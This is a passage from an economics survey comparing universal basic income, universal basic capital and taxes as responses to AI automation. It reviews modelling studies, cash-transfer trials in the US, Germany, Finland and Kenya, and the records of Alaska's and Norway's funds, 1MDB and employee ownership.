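Total wages stay at 60, so people who own nothing gain from the doubling only through the payment or the stake. The stake pays more than either kind of cash whenever capital income is above its starting level of 40. If AI disappointed and capital income fell to 20 while wages stayed at 60, the stake would pay 6, cash tied to GDP 9.6 and cash tied to prices 12. The stake therefore acts as insurance, paying most when income moves from wages to capital.

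The state could match the stake's payments of 12, then 42 (or 21 if returns halved), by taxing capital income at 30% and paying out the revenue equally. What the payment is tied to matters more here than whether it is called UBI or UBC.

The example leaves out how the state gets the capital. If capital returns 8% a year, a stake that earns 12 a year costs 150, or one and a half years of GDP. A government that can't afford this has to take shares from their owners or build up the stake slowly, in which case it might miss much of the growth.

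### Which schemes reduce inequality

Growiec and colleagues compare policies in a model that specifies the technology but leaves saving behaviour and market structure largely open. They find that UBI alone does not reduce inequality, which they measure by the variance of incomes. If one person earns 10 and another 110, a payment of 12 to each raises their incomes to 22 and 122, so the gap is still 100. A relative measure would show a fall in inequality, since the richer person now has about five and a half times as much as the poorer one instead of eleven times. The tax that pays for a UBI does narrow the absolute gap.

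When all income comes from capital, a tax at rate t, paid out equally, shrinks every gap to

(1 − t) × its old size.

A 30% tax on capital income, paid out equally as a universal basic income (UBI), leaves 70% of each gap in capital income between people. Moving 30% of everyone's capital into equal shares, a form of universal basic capital (UBC), has the same effect, so the two policies give people the same incomes. Under the tax, however, the original owners still hold the capital, and they can hide income, move capital abroad or lobby for the UBI to grow more slowly than profits. Growiec and colleagues expect these temptations to be weaker under UBC, though they call this speculative.

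They are most sceptical of a "token tax" on the use of AI models. It could reduce inequality at first, because the ownership of AI companies is even more concentrated than that of other capital. But in their model the owners of computers and robots eventually collect nearly all income, so a tax on software would raise little. This result assumes that AI developers can't keep charging far more than their models cost to run.

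### Whether payments change the incentive to automate

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask whether these policies would slow automation. Their model starts from the same shrinking market as *The Reverse Big Push*, but here each firm takes account of its own part of the lost sales. Each firm automates a share of its tasks equal to

(s − ℓ/N) ÷ k,

where s is the saving from automating a task, ℓ is the spending that all firms together lose, N is the number of firms and k is a measure of how quickly tasks become harder to automate.

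One of their examples, scaled up, has seven similar firms. Each pays $100 for a task done by a person or $30 for the same task done by AI, a saving of $70. Fitting the AI system into the firm costs nothing for the easiest task and rises steadily to $100 for the hardest. Each automated task costs the seven firms $35 in lost sales, but only $5 of that falls on the firm that automated it. Each firm therefore automates 65% of its tasks. If the firms acted together, they would count the whole $35 and stop at 35%.

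| Policy | Share of tasks automated |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| UBI | 65% |
| Tax of 30% on profits | 65% |
| Workers receive 30% of profits | 64% |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% |
| Tax of $30 per automated task | 35% |

A UBI doesn't change the result because employed and displaced people receive the same amount, so it raises every firm's sales by a fixed sum regardless of what the firm automates. A 30% profit tax reduces the gain from automating another task but doesn't eliminate it. Profit-sharing returns some of the lost spending to firms, but most of it goes to rivals, so no single firm gives it much weight when deciding what to automate. Only the tax on automated tasks charges a firm for the sales other firms lose when it automates.

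Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model a UBI that the state funds from general revenue, and they don't claim that this result holds for every UBI. Payments aimed at people who lose their jobs, such as wage insurance, replace some of the lost spending. They don't slow automation, but they make it less harmful. If they halved the $35 loss, each firm would automate 67.5% of its tasks and firms acting together would automate 52.5%, so the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 15. A UBI could also increase automation slightly, since higher sales attract new firms and each firm then bears a smaller part of the loss it causes.

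The model's basic version assumes that firms' owners spend nothing on the firms' products and that wages never change. Relaxing either assumption narrows the gap between 65% and 35% but usually doesn't close it. The firms also produce the same quantity however much they automate, so the lost sales appear as lower prices. Customers who still have an income benefit from those prices, but the model counts only wages and profits as welfare, which makes automation look worse than it is.

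The model tests whether a policy slows automation, while most supporters of UBI want it to share automation's proceeds. A public fund that controlled all seven firms could do both, because it would bear the whole $35 loss and so choose 35% automation. It could also raise prices, because the firms would no longer compete with one another.

### How much a government could collect

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, works out how productive AI must become before its profits can pay for a UBI without new taxes or new jobs. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3.1 trillion, or 11% of GDP. Nayebi assumes that machines do a fixed 42% of tasks and that the government collects 14.5% of the income from AI capital after the costs of running and overseeing the AI systems. That rate is in line with the effective federal tax rate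 on company profits. Under these assumptions, AI would have to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation. It would reach that threshold around 2031 if its productivity doubled every two years, and around 2052 if it doubled every ten.

The numbers behind this threshold don't add up. If costs take half of the income, the government collects 14.5% of the other half, or 7.25% of the total. To raise 11% of GDP, AI capital would have to earn

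11 ÷ 0.0725 = 152% of GDP,

and owners can't receive more than the whole of national income. Nayebi also considers a government share of one third, which lowers the threshold to about three times earlier automation. In that case capital has to earn 66% of GDP, which is high but possible. The model is therefore better evidence that today's tax rates could not pay for such a UBI than that AI will soon make one affordable.

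Nayebi finds that monopoly lowers the threshold. A developer without rivals can charge more, so there is more profit for the government to share. The effect is probably too large in the model, where a single supplier's extra profit equals all of GDP. The effect also depends on the government collecting its share of the profit. If the profit is not taxed, people pay monopoly prices and get nothing back. Even a fully funded UBI buys less when prices are higher.

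In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate how the US federal budget would change under unchanged tax and spending rules. They compare four scenarios over 30 years with official projections, in which federal debt rises from 101% to 175% of GDP. They don't say how likely each scenario is.

| Extra productivity growth per year | Workers who lose their place in work | Who receives the extra income | Reduction in debt, as a share of GDP |
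|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 points |
| 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth | 49 points |
| 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth | 49 points |
| 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 49 points |

In the last scenario, productivity gains are twice as large, but the debt falls no more than in the previous two. The government collects on average 25.9% of the richest fifth's income, but Dynan and colleagues estimate that it would collect only about 15% of the new capital income. If the richest fifth had received the gains partly as pay, the debt would have fallen by 94 points. Under current rules, a shift from wages to capital therefore weakens the government's finances just as more people need its help.

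In the worked example, a 15% tax on capital income would raise 21 after AI doubled GDP. That would cover the payment of 12 tied to prices but not the payment of 24 tied to GDP.

A full UBI would cost much more than the savings in these scenarios suggest. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each American $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. Replacing existing benefits with a UBI would leave current recipients worse off unless total spending rose a great deal, because a UBI sends more money to childless adults of working age than current programmes do.

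### Taxes, shares and the incentive to invest

A machine that returns 10% a year before tax returns 7% after a 30% tax, so an investor who needs 8% won't buy it. Taking 30% of existing shares once doesn't change the return on the next machine, but investors may expect the government to do it again. A permanent rule that firms hand over 30% of all new shares would discourage investment in the same way as the tax, because the investor would keep only 70% of the return.

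Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, look for taxes that avoid this problem. They favour taxing consumption while wages are shrinking but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Suppose the tax takes 20% of everything people spend. Someone with $100 can buy $80 of goods now, or invest until the money doubles and then buy $160. Waiting still doubles what they can buy, so a constant tax doesn't discourage saving. Their summary, *The future of tax policy* (2026), adds that governments should distinguish AI services for final users from AI that firms use as a productive investment. Governments would tax a household's chatbot subscription but not the software company's agents.

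A consumption tax collects little from people who reinvest most of their income. At a 20% rate, an owner who earns $10 million and spends $1 million pays $200,000, or 2% of income, while a worker who spends everything pays 20%. A UBI funded by the tax would return more to most workers than they paid, but the owner's wealth would keep growing. Growiec and colleagues accordingly find that a consumption tax reduces inequality less than a tax on capital. They note that Korinek and Lockwood support giving people shares in AI companies early, partly because this could make high capital taxes unnecessary later.

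Consumption taxes would fail if autonomous AI systems used much of the economy's output to build more of themselves. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' resources directly, and they compare setting the rate to deciding how much to harvest from a growing stock of fish. Suppose a stock of 100 grows by 20% a year before the harvest. Taking 15% of it provides 15 in the first year, three times as much as taking 5%. After 20 years, taking 5% provides 82 a year because it has left a much larger stock, while taking 15% provides 40. The best rate depends on how much people value current income compared with future income.

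Governments could tax capital more heavily if its returns were high. In Korinek and Suh's model of a fully automated economy, capital produces 50% of its own value a year, and investors need 14% to keep investing. A 60% tax on that output would leave them 20%, so they would keep investing, though more slowly.

### Capital flight and countries that import their AI

Owners can also move capital abroad to avoid tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a wealth tax that people can partly escape. Based on earlier estimates, it assumes that a 2% annual tax leads people to hide about 1.5% of their taxable wealth and eventually move about 4% of their shares abroad. Even with these losses, the tax cuts the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, while an income tax combined with a UBI leaves it almost unchanged. This is a limited objection to UBI, because people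 who spend the payments on rent and food are better off without becoming wealthier.

Wossnig's main result concerns countries that use AI owned abroad. In the model, firms there pay the foreign developer a licence fee of about an eighth of national output. If the invented software company were British and its AI supplier American, Britain could tax the company's $22.5 million profit at stage three, but that tax would miss the $7 million paid to the supplier, which would be a business cost. A tax on wealthy British residents would miss it too. Britain could instead tax the supplier's British sales, or withhold part of the payment before it left the country. A 10% levy would bring in $0.7 million, although a supplier with few rivals might raise its price in response.

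If the government does nothing, foreign owners reinvest their fees in the importing country and come to own about 70% of its capital. If the fee grows with automation instead of staying at an eighth of output, they end up owning almost all of the capital. The country's income statistics could then show less inequality. Growiec and colleagues point out that sending profits abroad removes the highest incomes from those statistics while making the country poorer.

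The two models differ on what would be worth taxing. Wossnig assumes that AI developers keep a lasting fee for their models, while Growiec and colleagues expect the income to pass to owners of hardware. Strong open-weight AI models would support the second view. An importing country would then gain more from taxing or owning the data centres and robots within its borders.

Owning shares also helps a government get around some forms of tax avoidance. Dynan and colleagues observe that companies avoid tax to pay their shareholders more, so a government that holds shares gains from the same accounting that costs it tax revenue. A public fund can also hold foreign shares and so recover some of the fees that its citizens pay to foreign companies. Singapore's GIC, for example, already holds shares in Anthropic. Foreign shareholding doesn't help poor countries that import AI but have no savings to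 invest.

### Who bears the investment risk

When people are paid from capital income, someone has to bear the losses if that income falls. With a fixed UBI, the government bears them and has to raise taxes, borrow or cut other spending. With individual shares, each household bears its own losses. If two people each hold $10,000 of shares when a crash halves prices, one who sells to pay the rent gets $5,000, while one who waits for prices to recover fully loses nothing.

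Dynan and colleagues describe individual accounts that range from index funds people can sell at any time to claims on a public fund that they can't trade or borrow against. Tighter rules prevent bad financial decisions and cost less to run, but they may leave people feeling that they own nothing. Some intermediate designs would let people cash in their claims only at retirement or after certain events.

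A public fund spreads the risk across the population, but the government must make choices that households don't face. If it borrows to buy shares, it must pay interest even when the shares lose value. Budget forecasts can hide that danger by counting the expected gains but not the risk. A fund that buys only listed companies may miss much of AI's growth, because the proportion of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Investing in private firms is more complicated and would produce some conspicuous losses.

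A fund can also smooth its payments, which a household with a small account can't easily do. Suppose a fund pays out 4% of its average value over the past five years. If it is worth 100 for four years and falls to 50 in the fifth, the average is 90, so the payment falls by 10% instead of 50%. If the fund stays at 50, the payment keeps falling for another four years until it reaches half its old level.

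## Trials of unconditional cash payments

Models of a universal basic income depend on assumptions about how people would respond to the money. Researchers have studied those responses by paying randomly chosen people a regular income without conditions and comparing them with similar people who received little or nothing. Four trials provide much of the evidence.

| | Texas and Illinois | Germany | Finland | Kenya |
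|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who received money | 1,000 people on low incomes | 107 people living alone | 2,000 unemployed people | Every adult in 195 villages |
| Payment | $1,000 a month | €1,200 a month | €560 a month | About $22.50 a month, or about $500 once |
| Duration | 3 years from 2020 | 3 years from 2021 | 2017 and 2018 | 12 years or 2 years from 2018, or a single payment |
| Comparison group | 2,000 people on $50 a month | 1,580 people, unpaid except for surveys | Other unemployed people on ordinary benefits | 100 villages without payments |
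| Effect on work | 1.4 fewer hours a week | 1.3 fewer hours a week, possibly by chance | Small increase, unclear cause | No change in total hours |

### Texas and Illinois

According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, the American trial grew out of OpenAI head Sam Altman's belief that people may need a basic income as AI replaces them at work. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their households had an average income of $29,900 the year before they enrolled. The payments raised that income by about 40%.

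*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group, and that recipients and their partners cut their working hours by about the same amount. For every dollar paid, household income from other sources was about 29 cents lower, so raising a household's total income by $1,000 took payments of about $1,400.

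Recipients used the extra time mainly for leisure. They didn't spend more time on childcare or looking for work, and they didn't find better jobs. They were more interested in starting a business but no more likely to do so. They spent almost all the money as it arrived, mostly on everyday goods and services, and finished with no clear gain in net worth. They reported higher wellbeing in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second.

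### Germany

The German recipients were also aged 21 to 40, but they lived alone and few were out of work. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no change in the proportion who had a job. Some moved from full-time to part-time work, and the state lost tax and insurance revenue worth about 7.5% of the payments.

The German trial was too small to show that Germans respond differently from Americans, although its result looks better for basic income. The two trials estimated nearly the same fall in hours. The German trial had only 107 recipients, so its data are compatible with anything from 3.3 fewer hours a week to 0.6 more, and with a five-percentage-point fall in employment, which is larger than the American estimate.

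The results for wellbeing differ. In *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) report that recipients' mental health and wellbeing rose by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the control group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average recipient would score higher than about 65% of the control group. Recipients also slept longer and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. Nearly all of the gain in mental health and wellbeing remained 18 months after the last payment.

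Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the Germans gained more because each controlled the whole payment, while the American households averaged three people. They also mention Germany's stronger safety net. Savings may matter as much. The Germans saved about a third of the money, or roughly €14,000 over three years, and still had savings after the payments ended. No trial has varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows which of them caused the larger gains.

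### Finland

The Finnish payment replaced the minimum unemployment benefit, so recipients received little extra money while they were out of work. The main change was that they kept the payment if they found a job and no longer had to prove they were looking for one. The trial therefore shows more about removing conditions from a benefit than about giving people more money.

*Removing welfare traps*, by Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, estimates that recipients worked 1.5 more days in the first year than the control group, which averaged 49 days. That difference could easily be due to chance. In the second year the difference was 6.6 days, but the government had tightened the rules for unemployment benefits in January 2018. The change affected the two groups differently, so the trial can't separate its effect from that of the basic income.

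*Results of the basic income experiment* (2020), from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, reported that recipients were more satisfied with their lives and under less mental strain. *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, a later study that used official registers instead of surveys, found that recipients bought fewer psychiatric drugs and made fewer primary care visits for mental health while the payments lasted, but these effects largely faded afterwards.

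### Whole villages in Kenya

In the other three trials, most of the recipients' neighbours and employers saw no change. In rural Kenya, by contrast, the charity GiveDirectly paid every adult in some villages. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compared three designs. Adults in 44 villages were promised a monthly payment for 12 years, those in 80 villages received the same monthly payment for two years, and those in 71 villages received about $500 at once. The researchers surveyed all three groups about two years after payments began, when the groups had received similar amounts but only the first expected more.

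Total hours of work didn't fall. People did less paid farm work and spent more time on their own businesses, most of which were shops. In the 12-year villages, the number of non-farm businesses rose by 25%, and their net revenue nearly doubled. Reports of depression fell in all three groups.

These results are compatible with the American ones. Many Kenyan villagers couldn't borrow enough to open a shop, so the money let them do profitable work they couldn't do before. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis of Unconditional cash*, summarises an analysis of 115 studies of 72 programmes in low- and middle-income countries, which also found that payments increased both income and work.

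Paying whole villages also let researchers observe effects on the local economy. Shops had more customers, and wages for hired workers rose as villagers left farm jobs. Landowners said their land had gained more in value than their households had received in payments. New buildings explain only part of that increase.

The researchers found no clear rise in prices at nearby markets, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. A related Kenyan study measured inflation of only 0.1% after payments worth 15% of local GDP. A reader commenting on *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study* asked for measurements of how people in neighbouring villages fared, which the trial wasn't designed to provide.

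Comparing 12 years of payments with two isolates the effect of promising a longer income. People expecting ten more years of payments put much more into savings clubs, and their villages seem to have gained more businesses, though the difference in businesses could be chance. People therefore act on payments they haven't yet received, and a two-year trial can't show how they would treat a lasting income.

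### Smaller American trials

The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 American pilots in the past decade. Most paid less than the Texas and Illinois trial or paid for a shorter time. Vivalt and colleagues cite two trials that found no effect on employment. One paid $400 a month for nine months in Chelsea, Massachusetts, and the other paid new mothers $333 a month for six years. In Compton, California, households that received an average of $450 a month for two years earned moderately less than the control group.

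An Iowa trial, whose results came out in June 2026, gave 110 participants $500 a month for two years. Iowa Public Radio's *Iowa basic income program generates an outcome not found in other states* (2026) reports that they saved more and felt less stress than a control group, but their total incomes were no different.

A trial with homeless Californians shows why a control group matters. In an early pilot, six of nine people moved into long-term housing after receiving monthly payments. Henwood's *Getting $750 a Month Didn't End Homelessness* describes a larger randomised trial in which 103 people received $750 a month for a year. Nearly half were no longer homeless at the end, but almost the same proportion of the control group had found housing. Recipients spent 5% of the money on alcohol, cigarettes and illegal drugs.

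### How supporters and critics read the results

*Key Findings*, published by OpenResearch, the organisation behind the Texas and Illinois trial, reports that 72% of recipients were in work compared with 74% of the control group, or about eight fewer days of employment a year. This two-point difference is close to the 2.2-point gap in survey answers. Vivalt and colleagues prefer an estimate of 3.9 points, which combines the surveys with employers' reports to the state. The state records alone show a gap of 6.6 points. They leave out freelance and gig work, so they may exaggerate the fall in employment, but recipients didn't report doing more work of that kind.

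Supporters usually compare the results with the fear that people would stop working, and by that standard the effects are small. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, cites the American figures against "simplistic claims" that payments make people unwilling to work, and notes that more than half of the extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport. WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026), a university announcement about the German trial, is subtitled "Research Disproves Expectations". Basic Income Today goes further and repeats a claim by the charity that funded the German trial that recipients' working hours did not differ from the control group's. The trial's own estimate is a fall of 1.3 hours, which is statistically uncertain but does not show that there was no difference.

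The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs picks out larger gains for some groups in Finland's trial, such as 13.7 extra days of work in households with children (Social Europe's *Basic income*). Because researchers can divide a sample in many ways, some groups will show large gains by chance.

Critics ask whether the money leaves people able to support themselves. Fox News' *California ‘basic income’ experiment fails to provide ‘financial independence,’ study finds* reports on Yolo County, where families who were homeless or close to it received an average of $1,289 a month for two years. Most still couldn't meet all their needs, and car repairs or medical bills quickly wiped out their progress. This is a fair criticism of a programme meant to lift families out of poverty for good, but it matters less for an economy with little paid work, where payments would be meant to replace wages permanently.

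### Whether fewer hours are a loss

If workers' pay matches what their work adds to output, a small cut in everyone's hours reduces output by about

labour share × percentage fall in hours.

The American recipients worked about 5% less. If everyone did the same in an economy with the labour share of the invented software company at stage one, 67%, output would fall by about 3.3%. The fall would be 1% at the stage-two share of 20%, and 0.1% at the stage-three share of 2%. The same response to a payment would therefore do much less harm once AI does most of the work than while labour is scarce. Tax revenue from wages would also matter less, because there would be less of it to lose.

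Workers who check AI systems may be an exception, because their pay can be far below the damage they prevent. If one of the software company's 20 supervisors left at stage two, the wage bill would barely change, but the agents' work would get less checking.

Working fewer hours is also partly a benefit, since the American recipients could have kept working as before and chose more free time. Counting only the lost output leaves out what that time was worth to them.

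### What the trials cannot test

A thousand recipients spread over 19 counties can't change what employers do. If millions of people cut their hours, employers might buy more AI systems or raise wages, which would draw some people back to longer hours. Working less might also appeal more to people whose friends had time off too.

Donors funded the American, German and Kenyan payments, so nobody's taxes went up. Suppose a country with an average income of $48,000 pays everyone $12,000 a year, funded by a 25% income tax.

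| Income before tax | Tax | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $5,000 | $12,000 | $7,000 |
| $48,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $25,000 | $12,000 | −$13,000 |

After the payment and the tax, a person on $48,000 is no richer but keeps only 75 cents of each extra dollar earned. The trials measured how people respond to more money, but not to this weaker reward for working. The tax could make the total fall in hours larger by weakening that reward, or smaller if people on high incomes work more to make up their losses. Bernhard and colleagues say that a national scheme's scale and funding could lead to different results from theirs.

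Prices depend on what people buy and whether suppliers can make more of it. If every tenant in a town received $1,000 a month and nobody built new homes, landlords could take part of the money by raising rents. The rise in Kenyan land values is a reason to take this risk seriously, though it doesn't prove that rents rose.

The payments were also temporary. In Texas and Illinois, the fall in work grew over time, then seemed to shrink as recipients looked for jobs before the last payment. A permanent income might reduce work more. Alaska's annual dividend is permanent and goes to almost all residents, but it is much smaller.

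Most importantly, every trial took place in an economy with jobs, and the American payments added to wages. A household that lost its $29,900 income and received a single $12,000 payment would have 60% less to live on. Even the Kenyan gains came largely from people opening shops, which helps only while human shopkeepers can earn a living.

Wellbeing might also depend on work. Bohmann and colleagues think the German gains were probably larger because recipients kept their jobs, which gave them company, status and a daily routine. A job guarantee, under which the state offers work to anyone who wants it, might preserve some of these benefits. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) compares a job guarantee with basic income and draws on a trial in the Austrian town of Marienthal. Finland's recipients come closest to a population without work, since all were unemployed when the trial began. But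 they could still look for a job, and most people around them had one.

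## The record of public funds, employee ownership and share giveaways

The cash trials paid people for a limited time and gave them no assets. Several governments and many firms have instead given people a lasting claim on assets that earn money.

### Alaska's yearly dividend

In the 1970s, oil from Alaska's North Slope brought the state a windfall of nearly $900 million, which legislators quickly spent. Voters responded by creating the Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil royalties in shares and other assets. Since 1982 it has paid a dividend to almost everyone who has lived in Alaska for a year, including children. By law the total payout was to be about 10% of the fund's returns over the previous five years, split equally.

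The Alaska Permanent Fund held $91.9 billion at the end of its latest financial year, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). It sent the state $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. Nearly 600,000 people qualified for a dividend. Per recipient, the fund is worth about $153,000 and the transfer about $6,300. Each recipient's dividend was $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026)).

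The rest pays for public services. The state followed the formula until 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the payout. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled a year later that legislators must approve the dividend like any other spending, and they have argued over it ever since. For 2026, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed about $3,600 a person, which would have used about half of the state's savings. KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026) reports that the House dropped an even larger figure of $3,800. The final amount was the $1,000 that the Senate wanted.

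The argument for a smaller dividend is that Alaska needs the money for public services. In KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026), Bert Stedman, a senator who helps write the budget, said that schools were "literally falling apart". Gary Stevens, the Senate president, called these services a dividend, because Alaskans would otherwise pay for them through an income or sales tax. But an equal cut takes a larger share of income from poorer people. The $2,600 difference between the governor's figure and the final one is 13% of a $20,000 income and 1.3% of a $200,000 income.

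Legislators can also weaken the fund without changing the dividend. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not its accumulated earnings. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that, for the second year running, the state moved none of the earnings into the principal to make up for inflation. Those earnings are still in the fund, but a future legislature could spend them.

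### Whether the dividend reduced work

Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, studied whether the dividend led Alaskans to work less. Everyone in the state received it, so the two economists had no untreated Alaskans to compare with. They built a "synthetic Alaska", an average of other states weighted to match Alaska's employment, age mix, education and industries from 1977 to 1981. For the employment rate, the average combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. The estimated effect of the dividend is any gap that opened between the real and synthetic states after 1982.

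From 1982 to 2014, the employment rates of Alaska and the synthetic state differed by an average of 0.1 percentage points. To see whether that could be chance, Jones and Marinescu ran the same comparison 1,836 times with other states and starting years, where no dividend had been introduced. The gap was larger in 94% of those runs. The share of Alaskans working part-time was 1.8 points higher than in the synthetic state, an increase of 17%, and the increase was largest among married women. Some people probably moved from full-time to part-time jobs, though others may have taken a part-time job instead of not working.

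The employment result does not rule out a fall in employment, because its margin of error runs from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 3.3. A study of lottery winners suggests that the dividend should have cut employment by about 1.7 points, which is well inside that range. Jones and Marinescu think spending offset much of the cut, since people who receive dividends buy more from local businesses, which then hire. They estimate that this adds about one point. Their evidence is indirect. Signs of reduced work appear in industries that sell outside the state, but hardly at all in those that sell locally.

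Alaska provides the best evidence on a permanent payment to a whole population, but the payment is small. The average family received about $3,900 a year, a third of the annual payment in the Texas and Illinois trial. The comparison between Alaska and a mix of other states also relies on only five years of data from before the dividend began, and no mix of states depends on oil in quite the same way.

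### Norway's fund and its spending rule

Norway puts its oil and gas income into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad, and spends the returns on public services rather than paying dividends to individuals. According to Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, the fund holds $2.2 trillion, more than any other sovereign wealth fund, and contributes more to the national budget than oil does. Hill and Menke advocate a similar fund for the United States, but the size of Norway's is not in dispute.

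A guideline limits what Norway's government may take from the fund each year to the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government now puts at 3%. That would be about $66 billion today, or nearly $12,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. The annual payment in Nayebi's American UBI is about the same, so Norway, with about $390,000 in the fund per resident, could just about pay a basic income of that size, but it would have nothing from the fund left for schools and hospitals.

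Parliament approves the broad strategy of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the finance ministry writes its rules, and a separate arm of the central bank picks its investments. The ministry can't order the fund to rescue a failing Norwegian company, since the fund may not buy Norwegian shares. The guideline for government spending from the fund is about 3% of its value a year, but governments can exceed that in a bad year, so the guideline depends on politicians continuing to respect it.

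Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. It votes at nearly all of its companies' shareholder meetings and usually publishes its votes beforehand. In November 2025 it voted against a pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk at Tesla, where it held about 1% of the shares, but more than three-quarters of the votes were in favor. Holding small stakes in thousands of companies limits Norwegians' losses if one fails, but gives them little control over any of the companies. A public fund meant to give citizens a say over AI companies would need much larger stakes in them, which would make it less diversified.

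### Theft from Malaysia's 1MDB

Public ownership protects the public only if someone can stop the people in charge from taking the money. Malaysia's government set up 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB) as a state investment company in 2009. With no oil income to save, it borrowed $6.5 billion in 2012 and 2013 through bonds that Goldman Sachs arranged.

Najib Razak was Malaysia's prime minister and finance minister while he headed 1MDB's advisory board, and major decisions needed his written approval. The US Department of Justice concluded that officials and their associates had diverted more than $4.5 billion. They used some of it to buy mansions, paintings and a yacht and to help finance the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*. About $700 million reached Najib's bank accounts. Voters removed him from office in 2018, and a Malaysian court convicted him in 2020 over money from a former 1MDB subsidiary.

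The public owned 1MDB throughout, but Malaysians lacked an independent manager, published accounts they could trust and an auditor whom the company couldn't replace. Because the fund had borrowed its money, they were also left with its debts.

### Employee ownership

The most common form of employee ownership in the United States is the employee stock ownership plan, or ESOP, which grew out of Kelso's loan proposal. A trust borrows money to buy shares, often from an owner who is retiring. As the company repays the loan, the trust credits shares to employees, who usually cash them in when they leave or retire. A trustee normally casts most of the votes, so employees gain a right to the company's value but little control over it. Firms with ESOPs provide about 10% of private-sector jobs, and that proportion has stopped growing, according to *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work* (Freeman,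 2018).

The largest review of employee ownership and firm performance, a 2016 meta-analysis by O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé, combined 102 samples covering 56,984 firms. It found a positive correlation of 0.04, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The link is real but accounts for less than 0.2% of the differences in performance between firms. Kurtulus and Kruse found in 2017 that American listed companies with employee ownership cut fewer jobs in the recessions of 2001 and 2008 than similar companies without it.

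Firms choose whether to share ownership, which makes these comparisons hard to interpret. An owner can sell to an ESOP only if the company earns enough to repay the loan that funds the sale, so struggling firms rarely appear in the data. Managers who share ownership may also treat staff well in other ways. Comparing the same firm before and after it adopts a plan helps, but a firm may adopt one just when its prospects improve.

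Kim and Ouimet (2014), in *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership*, found that employee share plans holding less than 5% of a firm's shares raised both productivity and pay in medium-sized firms. Larger plans had smaller effects on average, partly because some firms used them to replace wages or to fend off a takeover. Incentives also weaken as a firm grows. If 100 employees own a firm equally, one who adds $1,000 to its profit receives $10 of it.

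Employee owners also have their jobs and savings in the same company. Staff at United Airlines accepted lower pay in 1994 in return for 55% of the shares, and the airline went bankrupt in 2002.

### Why employee ownership spreads little wealth in an automated firm

Hansmann's theory of ownership explains why such arrangements are uncommon and why automation would make them less useful. Workers, customers, suppliers and lenders could all own a firm. Anyone who deals with a firm without owning it risks exploitation, as when an employee has learned skills that no other employer wants. Owning the firm removes that risk but brings other costs, because owners have to watch the managers, settle disagreements and bear losses. Hansmann expects a firm to be owned by the group that keeps the combined costs of exploitation and ownership lowest.

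Investors often end up owning firms because they all want higher profits. Employee ownership works best when the employees do similar work, as partners in a law firm do. At United Airlines, the pilots and mechanics had different interests, and the flight attendants never joined the employee ownership plan.

In Hansmann's theory, the main gain from employee ownership is that it protects workers from the firm. That gain shrinks with the workforce. Suppose employees of the invented software company hold 30% of its shares and receive 30% of its profit:

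| | Employees | Their part of the profit | Per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one | 100 | $2.7 million | $27,000 |
| Stage two | 20 | $5.7 million | $285,000 |
| Stage three | None | None | None |

At stage two the plan makes 20 people rich. The other 80 would have cashed in their shares when they left, probably at a price that didn't include the later rise in profit. Under the theory, customers would be better owners, because lock-in makes them the easiest group for the company to exploit. If 3,000 customers owned it as a cooperative at stage three, each would get back $7,500 a year. But those customers are small businesses, and most households would still receive nothing.

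Freeman wants to expand employee ownership alongside pension funds and public wealth funds. He argues for starting while firms still need workers' help to introduce AI.

### Voucher privatisation

After communism, governments in eastern Europe owned most companies, and citizens had few savings to buy them with. So in 1992 Czechoslovakia let every adult buy a book of points for about a week's average wage. People could bid their points for shares in particular companies or hand them to an investment fund. The Czech Republic held a second round after the country split.

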